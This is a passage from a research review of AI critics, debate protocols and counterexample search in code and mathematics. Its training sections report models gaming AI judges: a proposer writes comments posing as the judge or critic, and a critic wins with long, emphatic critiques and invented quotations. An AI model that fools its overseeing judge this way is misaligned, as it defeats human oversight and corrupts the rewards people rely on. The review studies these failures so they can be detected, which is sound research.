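Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairings and made no clear difference for the other two. The judges improved mainly because they approved fewer wrong solutions, and they did not reject more correct ones. With Gemini, for example, the share of all puzzles on which the judge approved a wrong solution fell from 18.3% to 8.3%.

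A single critique gave almost all of the benefit. For the three pairings that gained, the judge's verdict after one critique matched its verdict after a full debate on 94 to 99% of tasks. One critique was also much cheaper, at about 2 cents per programming task for the larger Qwen pairing, versus 6 cents for a full debate.

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairings by two conditions: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. One of the programming tasks shows both. The program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, where a node's subtree size counts the node itself and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge replayed the examples from the problem statement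 and approved the program. When the critic was added, it pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2n − 1. The judge derived this bound itself, then made up its own test with n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have rejected the request, but it didn't.

The gpt-oss judge failed on a much simpler case. A program printed 4 for the input 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but misstated what the program printed. The judge then wrote a table that included a special rule for 0 that the program did not have, and approved the program with 99% confidence. A validator would have found the error by running the program.

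The evidence for this explanation is limited. The study covered only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them, so it can't show which one matters more. An AI model also labelled whether judges had checked the critic's points, and nobody compared its labels with a person's. The June update adds maths problems and reports gains for five of eight pairings, but it gives more reason to doubt the judges. When the larger Qwen critic was right, the judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.875, but when the critic was wrong it was only 0.466. Some of this gap arises because critics are more often wrong on hard problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

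The benefit also shrinks as the judge gets better. When a copy of the larger Qwen model acted as the judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3, because that judge was good at recognising wrong solutions on its own. Giving the original judge simpler instructions halved the advantage to about 7 points.

### Training against a judge

A judge that does well in such a test may do worse once models train against it, because training rewards anything that produces a favourable verdict. This is called reward hacking when the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied whether a critic makes it less of a problem. (RLAIF stands for "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", in which an AI judge provides the rewards.)

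One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solves a maths problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so if she won six of the eight votes, she received 0.75 and he received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

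Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments to her solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up after its peak. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% in a run that used the true answers as rewards. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two runs, or 2.1 of 4.7 points.

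Kenton and colleagues seem right to consider the stability more important than the higher peak. The two-point difference comes from a few training runs, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they count several attempts at one problem as independent. The drop in accuracy without a critic, by contrast, was large. Someone without the true answers would also have no way to know when to stop training.

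Bob, the critic, hacked the judge too. In early runs his critiques grew longer and longer, and they soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The main results come from runs that limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding the limit. Even then, Bob used bold type and capitals and insisted that Alice's errors were catastrophic. The limit may also leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

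Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty doesn't matter much in itself, because only Alice's first answer is used after training. Bob may lie as long as his attacks make her answers better. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable if the aim is to train Alice. But someone deciding whether to accept a particular claim relies on the verdict itself, which is wrong if a lie persuades the judge.

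### Frozen and co-trained critics

Training the critic along with the proposer takes more computation than keeping the critic fixed ("frozen"), and the evidence on whether it is worthwhile is mixed. *RLAC* found a benefit in its programming experiment. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. A critic that kept training stayed above 39%, even though its proposer ended up slightly better (93.3% against 92.1% on a standard benchmark) and so should have left fewer bugs to find. The frozen critic's tests had become small variations on earlier ones, and the proposer had learned to pass them.

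The biography results are harder to interpret. These figures are for the smaller model:

| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained proposer) | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Co-trained | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

With the frozen critic, the proposer scored higher but stated fewer facts. *RLAC* calls this a superficial improvement. The shorter biographies may be better for a reader who mainly wants to avoid errors, since they contain fewer errors. But neither version of the reward accounts for what a biography leaves out, so a proposer can do well by claiming less. If completeness matters, the task has to specify how much the biography must cover.

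In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from a stronger critic. For each of 28 questions, the team generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every combination. They then selected the solutions or critiques that did best with the judge, to imitate training without actually training the models. Adding an ordinary critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Selecting the best of ten critiques instead of a typical one made no detectable difference, but the team called this result inconclusive because the estimates were so noisy.

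Kenton and colleagues, however, report that frozen critics did no better than no critic in their preliminary training runs. These findings may be compatible, because training can teach a proposer a trick that works on question after question, which selecting among finished solutions can't do, and a frozen critic never learns to recognise the trick. A frozen critic is therefore probably good enough for checking the claims of a proposer that isn't learning from it. If the proposer trains against the critic for long, the critic should probably train as well.

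### Fabricated flaws

Language models have invented problems for as long as researchers have used them as critics. According to Elasky and colleagues, studies by William Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024 showed that AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and programs, but the models sometimes described flaws that did not exist.

In the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, the critic objected to a correct solution in 0.8 to 1.7% of puzzles and 3.0 to 10.7% of programming problems. These are percentages of all solutions, including incorrect ones. For the smallest critic, 65.2% of the solutions were correct, so it objected to about one correct solution in six (10.7 out of 65.2). In one case, a critic claimed to trace a program step by step but left out the line that reduced a counter. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated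 the same faulty trace.

These critics had not been trained to win. In training with the rewards that Kenton and colleagues used, and with a judge they had deliberately weakened, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable in this setting, although extra speeches had made no difference in the tests without training.

Allowing the critic to agree with the proposer is not enough; the reward for agreeing must also be at least as large as the reward for a weak objection. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because his reward still depended on votes against Alice.

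One way to arrange this is a penalty for failed objections. Suppose the critic earns 1 if its objection succeeds, loses λ if it fails, and gets 0 for agreeing. If the objection has probability p of succeeding, its expected reward is p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With no penalty, the critic should object whenever it has any chance of success. With a penalty of 1, it should object only if it expects to succeed more than half the time, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%.

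A high penalty for failed objections also makes the critic withhold real counterexamples that it is unsure of. In *RLAC*, about 60% of the statements that the co-trained critic objected to late in training were correct. A penalty of 1 would have given its typical objection a negative expected reward, yet the critic was useful because each failed objection used only one check. The penalty should therefore be close to zero when the validator is reliable and takes few resources to run.

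When a judge rules on an objection, p is the chance that the judge accepts it, whether or not it is true. A penalty therefore does little to stop a critic that can predict the judge's mistakes. It helps most against careless objections that the judge would reject.

In a comment on their June update, Elasky and colleagues describe a reward that they plan to test in training. When the two models disagree, the winner is rewarded and the loser is penalized. When they agree, both receive nothing if they are right and a penalty if they are wrong. This penalty gives the critic a reason not to agree with everything. It is unclear how well this will work, since preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

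Other methods reward the critic for what happens after the criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) gives the largest reward when a wrong solution becomes right and the largest penalty when a right one becomes wrong. This discourages harmful criticism, but it needs the correct answers during training. For tasks without such answers, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards the critic only if it names a real weakness, the proposer acts on the advice, and the revision improves that weakness.

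It is also possible to have a second model check the criticism, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did for mathematical proofs. Their critic reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first its reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where s' is the critic's score and s is the score that human experts gave. A critic could therefore earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the problems. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the critic's reward by this model's rating, which also runs from 0 to 1. A critic that gives the right score for invented reasons now gets 1 × 0 = 0.

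The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores it gave remained as accurate as before. The ratings come from the same model that provided the reward, so some of the rise may be due to the critic learning what that model rates highly. Still, the approach makes sense because checking a reported problem is usually easier than finding one, and the rating model learned from examples graded by experts.

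A critic's reason for objecting matters even when its verdict is right. If it rejects a false claim because of an invented counterexample, the proposer will correct the wrong thing, and the critic may reject a true claim next time. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other fields, with expert notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. Researchers can use these to measure separately how often a critic reaches the right verdict and how often it names the actual error. One part of the collection consists of arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify its errors.

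### Choices and warning signs

The designer should use a validator for every case that a validator can settle. For cases that need a judge, the designer also has to decide how long critiques may be, whether to reward agreement, and whether anyone checks the critic's reasons.

The critic's success rate doesn't reliably show whether these choices are working, because it rises both when the critic finds more real flaws and when it gets better at fooling the judge. The designer therefore needs to test the critic on some claims known to be true or false, including false ones inserted on purpose, and should keep them out of training.

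| Choice | Possible failure | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | It gives too many wrong answers | The proposer becomes less accurate than before training |
| Judge without a critic | The proposer learns to fool the judge | Rewards rise while accuracy on known claims falls |
| Judge with a critic | The judge accepts whatever the critic says | Its verdicts get much worse when the critic is wrong |
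| No limit on critiques | The critic wins by length or emphasis | Critiques grow, and the judge rejects more claims known to be true |
| Frozen critic | The proposer learns what the critic misses | The critic repeats itself and finds fewer of the errors that other checks still reveal |
| No reward for completeness | The proposer avoids criticism by claiming less | Outputs contain fewer statements |
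| No penalty for failed objections | The critic objects to everything | It almost never agrees, even with claims known to be true |
| High penalty for failed objections | The critic keeps quiet when unsure | It agrees with claims known to be false |
| Reward for the right verdict only | The critic invents its reasons | The flaws it names differ from those that experts found |

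## What AI critics can find

A critic's detection rate is the share of false claims for which it finds a valid counterexample within a given budget. This rate determines how much a failed search should raise confidence in a claim, so anyone planning to rely on a critic should estimate it first. For faulty computer programs, the best measured rates rose from under 9% in early 2025 to over two thirds in 2026, though on different tests. In mathematics, AI systems have refuted several famous conjectures, but nobody knows what share of false conjectures they would refute.

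### Estimating a detection rate

The basic method is to give the critic a set of false claims, with the budget it will have in real use, and count the valid counterexamples. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, define the rate this way for programs. If $q_i$ is the probability that the critic refutes claim i within T attempts, its detection rate over m false claims is

$$d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i.$$

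Running the critic once on each claim gives an estimate of d, but the estimate is very uncertain if the test is small. If a critic refutes 14 of 20 false claims, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. If it refutes 140 of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. Even then, the estimate only applies to claims like those in the test.

The false claims can be old mistakes or errors inserted on purpose. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, planted errors by removing one hypothesis at a time from undergraduate theorems. Removing a hypothesis doesn't always make a theorem false, so they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a checking program for each altered theorem and propose a counterexample. This left 4,707 of the 18,262 altered theorems, each with a working checker. They set aside 201 of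 these for testing. Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families refuted between 42% and 58% of the test theorems on the first attempt.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be in real use, because Gemini had already refuted the claims in the test. Tests built from old mistakes have a similar bias, since a false claim gets into such a test only after someone has found a counterexample.

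### Wrong programs

REFUTE, the test of contest programs that Sinha and colleagues published in February 2025, contains 324 wrong submissions from the website Codeforces. They chose recent submissions for which human experts had already found a failing input, so every program had at least one known counterexample.

One example is a program that should pick the most valuable set of items weighing no more than 9 kg. The program always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. This fails when there is one item worth \$8 that weighs 7 kg and three items that are each worth \$3 and weigh 3 kg. The program takes the \$8 item and then has no room for another, but the three cheaper items weigh exactly 9 kg and are worth \$9 together. Running the program alongside a correct one gives 8 and 9, which shows that the program doesn't always find the most valuable set.

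The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini with the ability to run code, found inputs that made fewer than 9% of the programs fail. Judging by its contest rating, it could solve up to 48% of the problems those programs were meant to solve. A model that can solve a problem could write its own correct program and compare the two programs' outputs on random inputs, but this only helps if random inputs are reasonably likely to expose the bug.

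Newer models do much better on similar tests. Shi and colleagues used programs that pass a public set of tests but fail the official ones. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of them with its reasoning mode on and 24% with it off. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two other collections of programs. The first comes from the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), another contest site, and its hard part contains 1,046 programs that had passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. The second contains solutions by people and AI models to USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) problems from 2026. The table shows the percentage of wrong programs that each critic broke.

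| Critic | UOJ, easy | UOJ, hard | USACO, easy | USACO, hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B without tools | 17 | 11 | 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B with tools | 41 | 31 | 79 | 46 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-35B with tools, after training | 61 | 51 | 97 | 79 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | 77 | 67 | 94 | 88 | 76 |

The highest score on the hard UOJ programs was 77%. None of these figures come from REFUTE, so they don't show exactly how much critics have improved since 2025, but the improvement is clearly large.

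The trained Qwen critic's rate ranges from 51% to 97% depending on the programs, so a single published figure is a poor guide to how a critic will do on somebody else's claims. Access to tools more than doubled the untrained model's overall rate.

Evaluations of critics should also count counterexamples, not just verdicts. Without tools, Qwen called 88% of the hard UOJ programs wrong but found counterexamples for only 11% of them. All of those programs were wrong, so a critic that called every program wrong without reading it would have scored 100% on verdicts. When Deng and colleagues rewarded a critic only for the right verdict, it drifted in this direction, going from using its tools 4.9 times per program to less than once.

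### Errors that the usual tests missed

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how much the source of test errors matters. The researchers gave five AI agents 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder. For each problem, an agent saw the problem statement and one correct program, and wrote inputs for testing other people's submissions. Each agent's tests caught 92 to 93% of the logic bugs in submissions that AtCoder had rejected.

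The researchers also ran the tests on 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted. The five agents together exposed 906 of these as faulty. The most successful agent found 597 of the 906 (66%) and the least successful found 514 (57%). If there are faulty submissions that no agent exposed, each agent's share of the total is even lower. Measuring the agents only on rejected submissions would have greatly overestimated their ability to find the bugs left in accepted ones.

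The overlap between critics' findings can help to estimate how many errors they all missed. Suppose one critic finds 60 errors, another finds 50, and 40 of these are the same errors. The first critic found 40 of the 50 errors that the second found, which suggests that the first detects 80% of errors and that there are 60 / 0.8 = 75 in total. Together they found 70, so about five remain.

This assumes that the critics miss errors independently, which is rarely true. Similar reasoning for the five AtCoder agents gives a total of about 914 faulty submissions, only eight more than they found. The true number is probably higher, because two of the agents used the same underlying model and a bug that is hard for one agent to find is likely to be hard for the others. Xie and colleagues also discarded 1,094 submissions that had failed only on inputs that broke the rules of the problem, and some of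 those may also have had real bugs.

### Objections to true claims

A critic's detection rate doesn't measure how it handles true claims, so the test should include some true claims. Zouak and colleagues used 347 true theorems for this. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate correct counterexamples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning that gave either partial credit or credit only for a complete counterexample.

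| Training | False claims refuted | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% |
| Imitation only | 35% | 0% |
| Imitation, then rewards with partial credit | 50% | 34% |
| Imitation, then rewards without partial credit | 50% | 65% |

Every claim in the imitation data was false, and the model learned to offer a "counterexample" to any claim it was given. Partial credit in the reward preserved much of this habit. The model received 0.35 for a case that met the hypotheses without breaking the conclusion, and lost 0.30 for answering that there was no counterexample. Both versions of the reward produced the same detection rate, so a test with only false claims would have missed the difference between them.

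### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes it as an explicit map of degree 7.

The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials. In three dimensions, such a map takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point (f, g, h), where f, g and h are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant is

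$$J = \det\begin{pmatrix} \partial f/\partial x & \partial f/\partial y & \partial f/\partial z \\ \partial g/\partial x & \partial g/\partial y & \partial g/\partial z \\ \partial h/\partial x & \partial h/\partial y & \partial h/\partial z \end{pmatrix}.$$

If J is not zero at a point, the map is one-to-one near that point. The conjecture was that if J is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has an inverse that is also made of polynomials. A map with an inverse can't send two different points to the same place.

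A counterexample must have a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant and no inverse, and two simple maps of the plane each meet only one of these conditions. The map (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, but its inverse is (x − y², y), so it agrees with the conjecture. The map (x², y) has no inverse because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but its determinant is 2x, which is not constant, so the conjecture doesn't apply to it.

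To check Alpöge's counterexample, a reader has to do two calculations:

1. Work out the nine derivatives, expand the determinant, and confirm that only a non-zero constant remains.
2. Put two different points into the map and confirm that the results are the same.

The first calculation is the longer one. Derivatives of polynomials of degree 7 have degree at most 6, so the determinant could have degree up to 18 and as many as 1,330 terms, all of which must cancel except the constant. Checking this is tedious by hand but easy for a computer algebra program. According to Liu, others verified the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle within a day.

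The same map refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged. It doesn't refute the two-dimensional version, which Liu says is the case experts mostly care about. That version remained open in November 2026.

### A certificate to check by hand

In January 2026, GPT-5 Pro found a counterexample to Problem 38 in the Count Ex Machina collection, one of the four questions that Borcea and Brändén asked in 2009. The counterexample is small enough to work through here.

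The question is about symmetric polynomials, which stay the same when their variables swap places. A symmetric polynomial in five variables whose terms all have degree 5 is a combination of seven standard polynomials, called Schur polynomials, one for each way of writing 5 as a sum of positive whole numbers. Let A be the coefficient of the Schur polynomial for 3 + 2, and B the coefficient of the one for 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

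Problem 38 is to determine whether A is always at most 5B for these two coefficients. The factor 5 is the number of ways to put the numbers 1 to 5 into a row of three boxes above a left-aligned row of two, so that the numbers increase along each row and down each column. The possible top rows are 123, 124, 125, 134 and 135.

The counterexample in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* is

$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{5}(5S - 4x_i), \qquad S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5.$$

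The problem requires p to be symmetric and "real stable", meaning that p is never zero when all the variables have positive imaginary parts. Swapping variables only reorders the factors of p, so p is symmetric. Each factor is one variable plus five times each of the others, so when all the variables have positive imaginary parts, every factor does too and can't be zero. Their product p can't be zero either, so p is real stable.

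To find A and B, let $e_k$ be the sum of all products of k different variables, so that $e_1 = S$. Multiplying out gives

$$p = 625e_1^5 + 2000e_1^3e_2 - 1600e_1^2e_3 + 1280e_1e_4 - 1024e_5.$$

A standard counting rule gives the number of copies of each Schur polynomial in each of these products.

| Product | Coefficient in p | Copies for 3 + 2 | Copies for 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1^5$ | 625 | 5 | 1 |
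| $e_1^3e_2$ | 2,000 | 2 | 1 |
| $e_1^2e_3$ | −1,600 | 0 | 1 |
| $e_1e_4$ | 1,280 | 0 | 1 |
| $e_5$ | −1,024 | 0 | 1 |

Therefore A = 5 × 625 + 2 × 2,000 = 7,125, and B = 625 + 2,000 − 1,600 + 1,280 − 1,024 = 1,281. Since 5 × 1,281 = 6,405, which is less than 7,125, the answer to Problem 38 is no.

### Conjectures that no single case can refute

Some disproofs need a longer check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, which means that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, it stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

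No single arrangement of points can refute the unit distance conjecture, because the conjecture allows exceptions for small n and doesn't specify what counts as small. A disproof needs a fixed c above zero and, for arbitrarily large n, arrangements of n points with at least $n^{1+c}$ unit distances. An internal OpenAI model produced such a family of arrangements in May 2026, using algebraic number theory. The evidence is a proof about infinitely many arrangements, and Liu reports that nine mathematicians verified and explained it.

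The polynomial Hirsch conjecture has a similar form. It concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another, in any number of dimensions. The conjecture was that some fixed polynomial in the number of flat sides limits this distance for all polyhedra. A single polyhedron can't refute that, because a larger polynomial could always accommodate it. The original Hirsch conjecture was stricter and gave an exact limit, so Francisco Santos was able to refute it in 2010 with one polytope in 43 dimensions.

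OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization. The proof passed the Lean proof checker, which matters more here than for the Jacobian conjecture because readers can't check the result with a short calculation.

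### Whether AI is mainly good at counterexamples

Most AI results on frequently mentioned open problems have not been counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100 problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

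This is good evidence against the idea for well-known problems. It doesn't show that AI is worse than people at finding counterexamples, because the shares also depend on which conjectures are false and which ones people had already settled. Less famous conjectures may be different, since the models proposed more counterexamples than proofs in Jenne and colleagues' random sample.

### Why published successes do not give a detection rate

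Suppose a company has its model search for counterexamples to 1,000 open conjectures and publishes ten refutations. If 20 of the conjectures were false, the model refuted half of the false ones, but if 500 were false, it refuted only 2%. The ten publications would look the same in both cases, and readers usually don't learn that there were 1,000 attempts.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) makes this complaint about recent announcements and instead reports results on a fixed list of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them (30%) with up to \$50 for each conjecture. On a random subset of 100, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% with up to \$200 each. The share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so a rate is hard to interpret without the budget.

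In some tests, the model also had help that a critic wouldn't have in practice. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026), the model produced a correct disproof in seven of eight runs, but it was told that counterexamples existed and asked to prove that they did. When the answer is unknown, Huang suggests running separate attempts at a proof and a disproof, which would cost about twice as much. The success rate also doesn't apply to false conjectures in general, because mathematicians had just disproved this one. Anthropic had reported a disproof of the same conjecture by a Claude model, but not how often the model succeeded or what the runs cost.

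Even a complete record of attempts on open conjectures leaves the detection rate uncertain, because some of the unresolved ones may be false. If a critic correctly refutes r conjectures and leaves u unresolved, the number of false ones is somewhere between r and r + u, so

$$\frac{r}{r+u} \le d \le 1.$$

Jenne and colleagues' sample has 70 proposed counterexamples and 75 unresolved conjectures, so d could be anywhere from 48% to 100%, even if every proposed proof and counterexample were right.

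## Finding a single counterexample among very many cases

A critic's detection rate depends heavily on how rare the counterexamples are. Suppose a claim covers a million cases and exactly one of them is bad. Checking 1,000 cases at random finds it 0.1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 950,000 checks. The search is much easier if bad cases are more common:

| Bad cases in a million | Chance that 1,000 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
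|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 950,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 29,500 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 299 |

A critic can improve on these numbers only if it has some idea where the bad case is. If it narrows the million cases down to 2,000 candidates and the bad case is among them, 1,000 checks will find it half the time, 500 times as often as random checking would. But if the critic's list includes the bad case only 60% of the time, the overall chance drops to 30%, and checking the whole list raises it only to 60%.

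Theoretical work on debate studies how far two AI systems can narrow the search for a counterexample when the judge can check very little. The most recent results imply that, in the worst case, they can't narrow it much for a universal claim about unrelated cases.

### How counterexamples stay hidden

In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, exactly half of the numbers from 1 to 10 do: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 (which is 2 × 2 × 2). The conjecture first fails at n = 906,150,257, where 453,075,128 numbers have an odd number of prime factors and 453,075,129 have an even number. Someone who checked every n in order would have seen more than 906 million confirmations before reaching this counterexample.

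Brian Haselgrove refuted it another way in 1958, by proving that a counterexample must exist without producing one. Minoru Tanaka found the smallest, near 906 million, in 1980. Most of the next 338,000 numbers are counterexamples too, so picking values of n at random below a billion would turn one up about once in 3,000 to 6,000 tries, although each try requires a long count. The order of a search can matter as much as its length, but before 1958 nobody had a good reason to look near 906 million.

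People also hide counterexamples on purpose. Sinha and colleagues built REFUTE to test how well AI models can break faulty programs. To filter out programs that were too easy to break, they had a model write a random input generator for each of 403 problems without seeing the faulty program, and ran each generator for up to a minute. The generators broke 58 of the programs. Of the remaining 345, 21 contained code that somebody had deliberately inserted to give a wrong output only if a particular, unlikely constant appeared in the input. Sinha and colleagues also removed these 21, which they suspect the programmers wrote to bait other contestants, who earn points for breaking submissions.

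If such a constant is one of the $2^{32}$ possible values of a 32-bit number, testing a million random inputs finds it about 0.02% of the time. Anyone who reads the program finds it at once, because the constant is written there. But a more careful saboteur could have the program apply a cryptographic hash function to its input and compare the result with a stored value. A reader would then see that there is a trigger but would have no practical way to work out which input sets it off. In debates, too, both sides may know that there is a flaw while neither can find it.

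### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The original theory of debate avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters can compute anything. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that such debaters enable a judge with limited time to settle any question in the class PSPACE. A computer can answer these questions using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, so it includes universal claims about $2^n$ cases.

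One of their examples is counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and so on. After about 20 splits, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check that one number.

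The same procedure works for a universal claim. Alice says that all million cases are good, Bob points to the half that contains the bad one, and after 20 halvings the judge looks at a single case. However, Bob has to choose the right half every time. If he guesses, he gets all 20 choices right about once in a million debates, which is no better than picking a case at random.

Checking a counterexample therefore takes the judge little work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge has to read if the debaters are all-powerful. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a circuit with a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads about 20 bits to learn which gate Bob named, and three more, the gate's output and two inputs, to check it. In general,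 the judge has to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits for a circuit with s gates. The hard part is finding the faulty gate, which the theory assumes an all-powerful debater can do.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported how much the limits of real debaters matter. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and fixed several problems with the rules, but one remained, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

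They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knew its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to defend the claim that it is prime can pick some number X and argue:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor from X upwards, apart from itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that for such large numbers.

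Dishonest debaters can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one side calls sound and the other says contains an error it can't locate. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly even if it is dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a good judge. An honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof about a primality test are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find any is stronger evidence that none exist. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To construct a misleading argument, a debater picks a related statement that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then assumes the statement is true and repeats the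 process. If the answer is wrong and ten such statements are independent, the chance that all ten are true is less than one in a thousand. At least one statement is then almost certainly false, but each one on its own looks like something an honest debater might say.

Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. One honest argument about icebergs ran to more than 20 statements before any branch reached something a judge could check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can't locate errors, a judge should trust an argument only if it is small enough that a random search would probably find any error, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it contains many errors.

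A universal claim about a million unrelated cases is neither small nor robust. Here obfuscation takes no skill, since the proposer can list the cases and say each one is fine.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* drops the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. Alice must write out every step of an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Bob reads it and names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

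This works because Alice can't leave anything out and Bob can check everything himself. The theory assumes both debaters can accurately predict what the human judge would say about any step. The debaters still have to search exhaustively so that the judge doesn't have to. For a claim about a million contracts, Alice writes a million verdicts, and Bob checks up to a million of them before he shows one to the judge.

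The paper also considers judges whose answers vary, for example because different people answer. It then has to assume that small errors don't change the conclusion much. If a researcher asks n people a yes-or-no question, a mistake about one person's answer changes the fraction of yes answers by only 1/n, but it always changes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even.

This fragility is called sensitivity, and later work on debate has made it the central concept.

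### Giving probabilities instead of pointing

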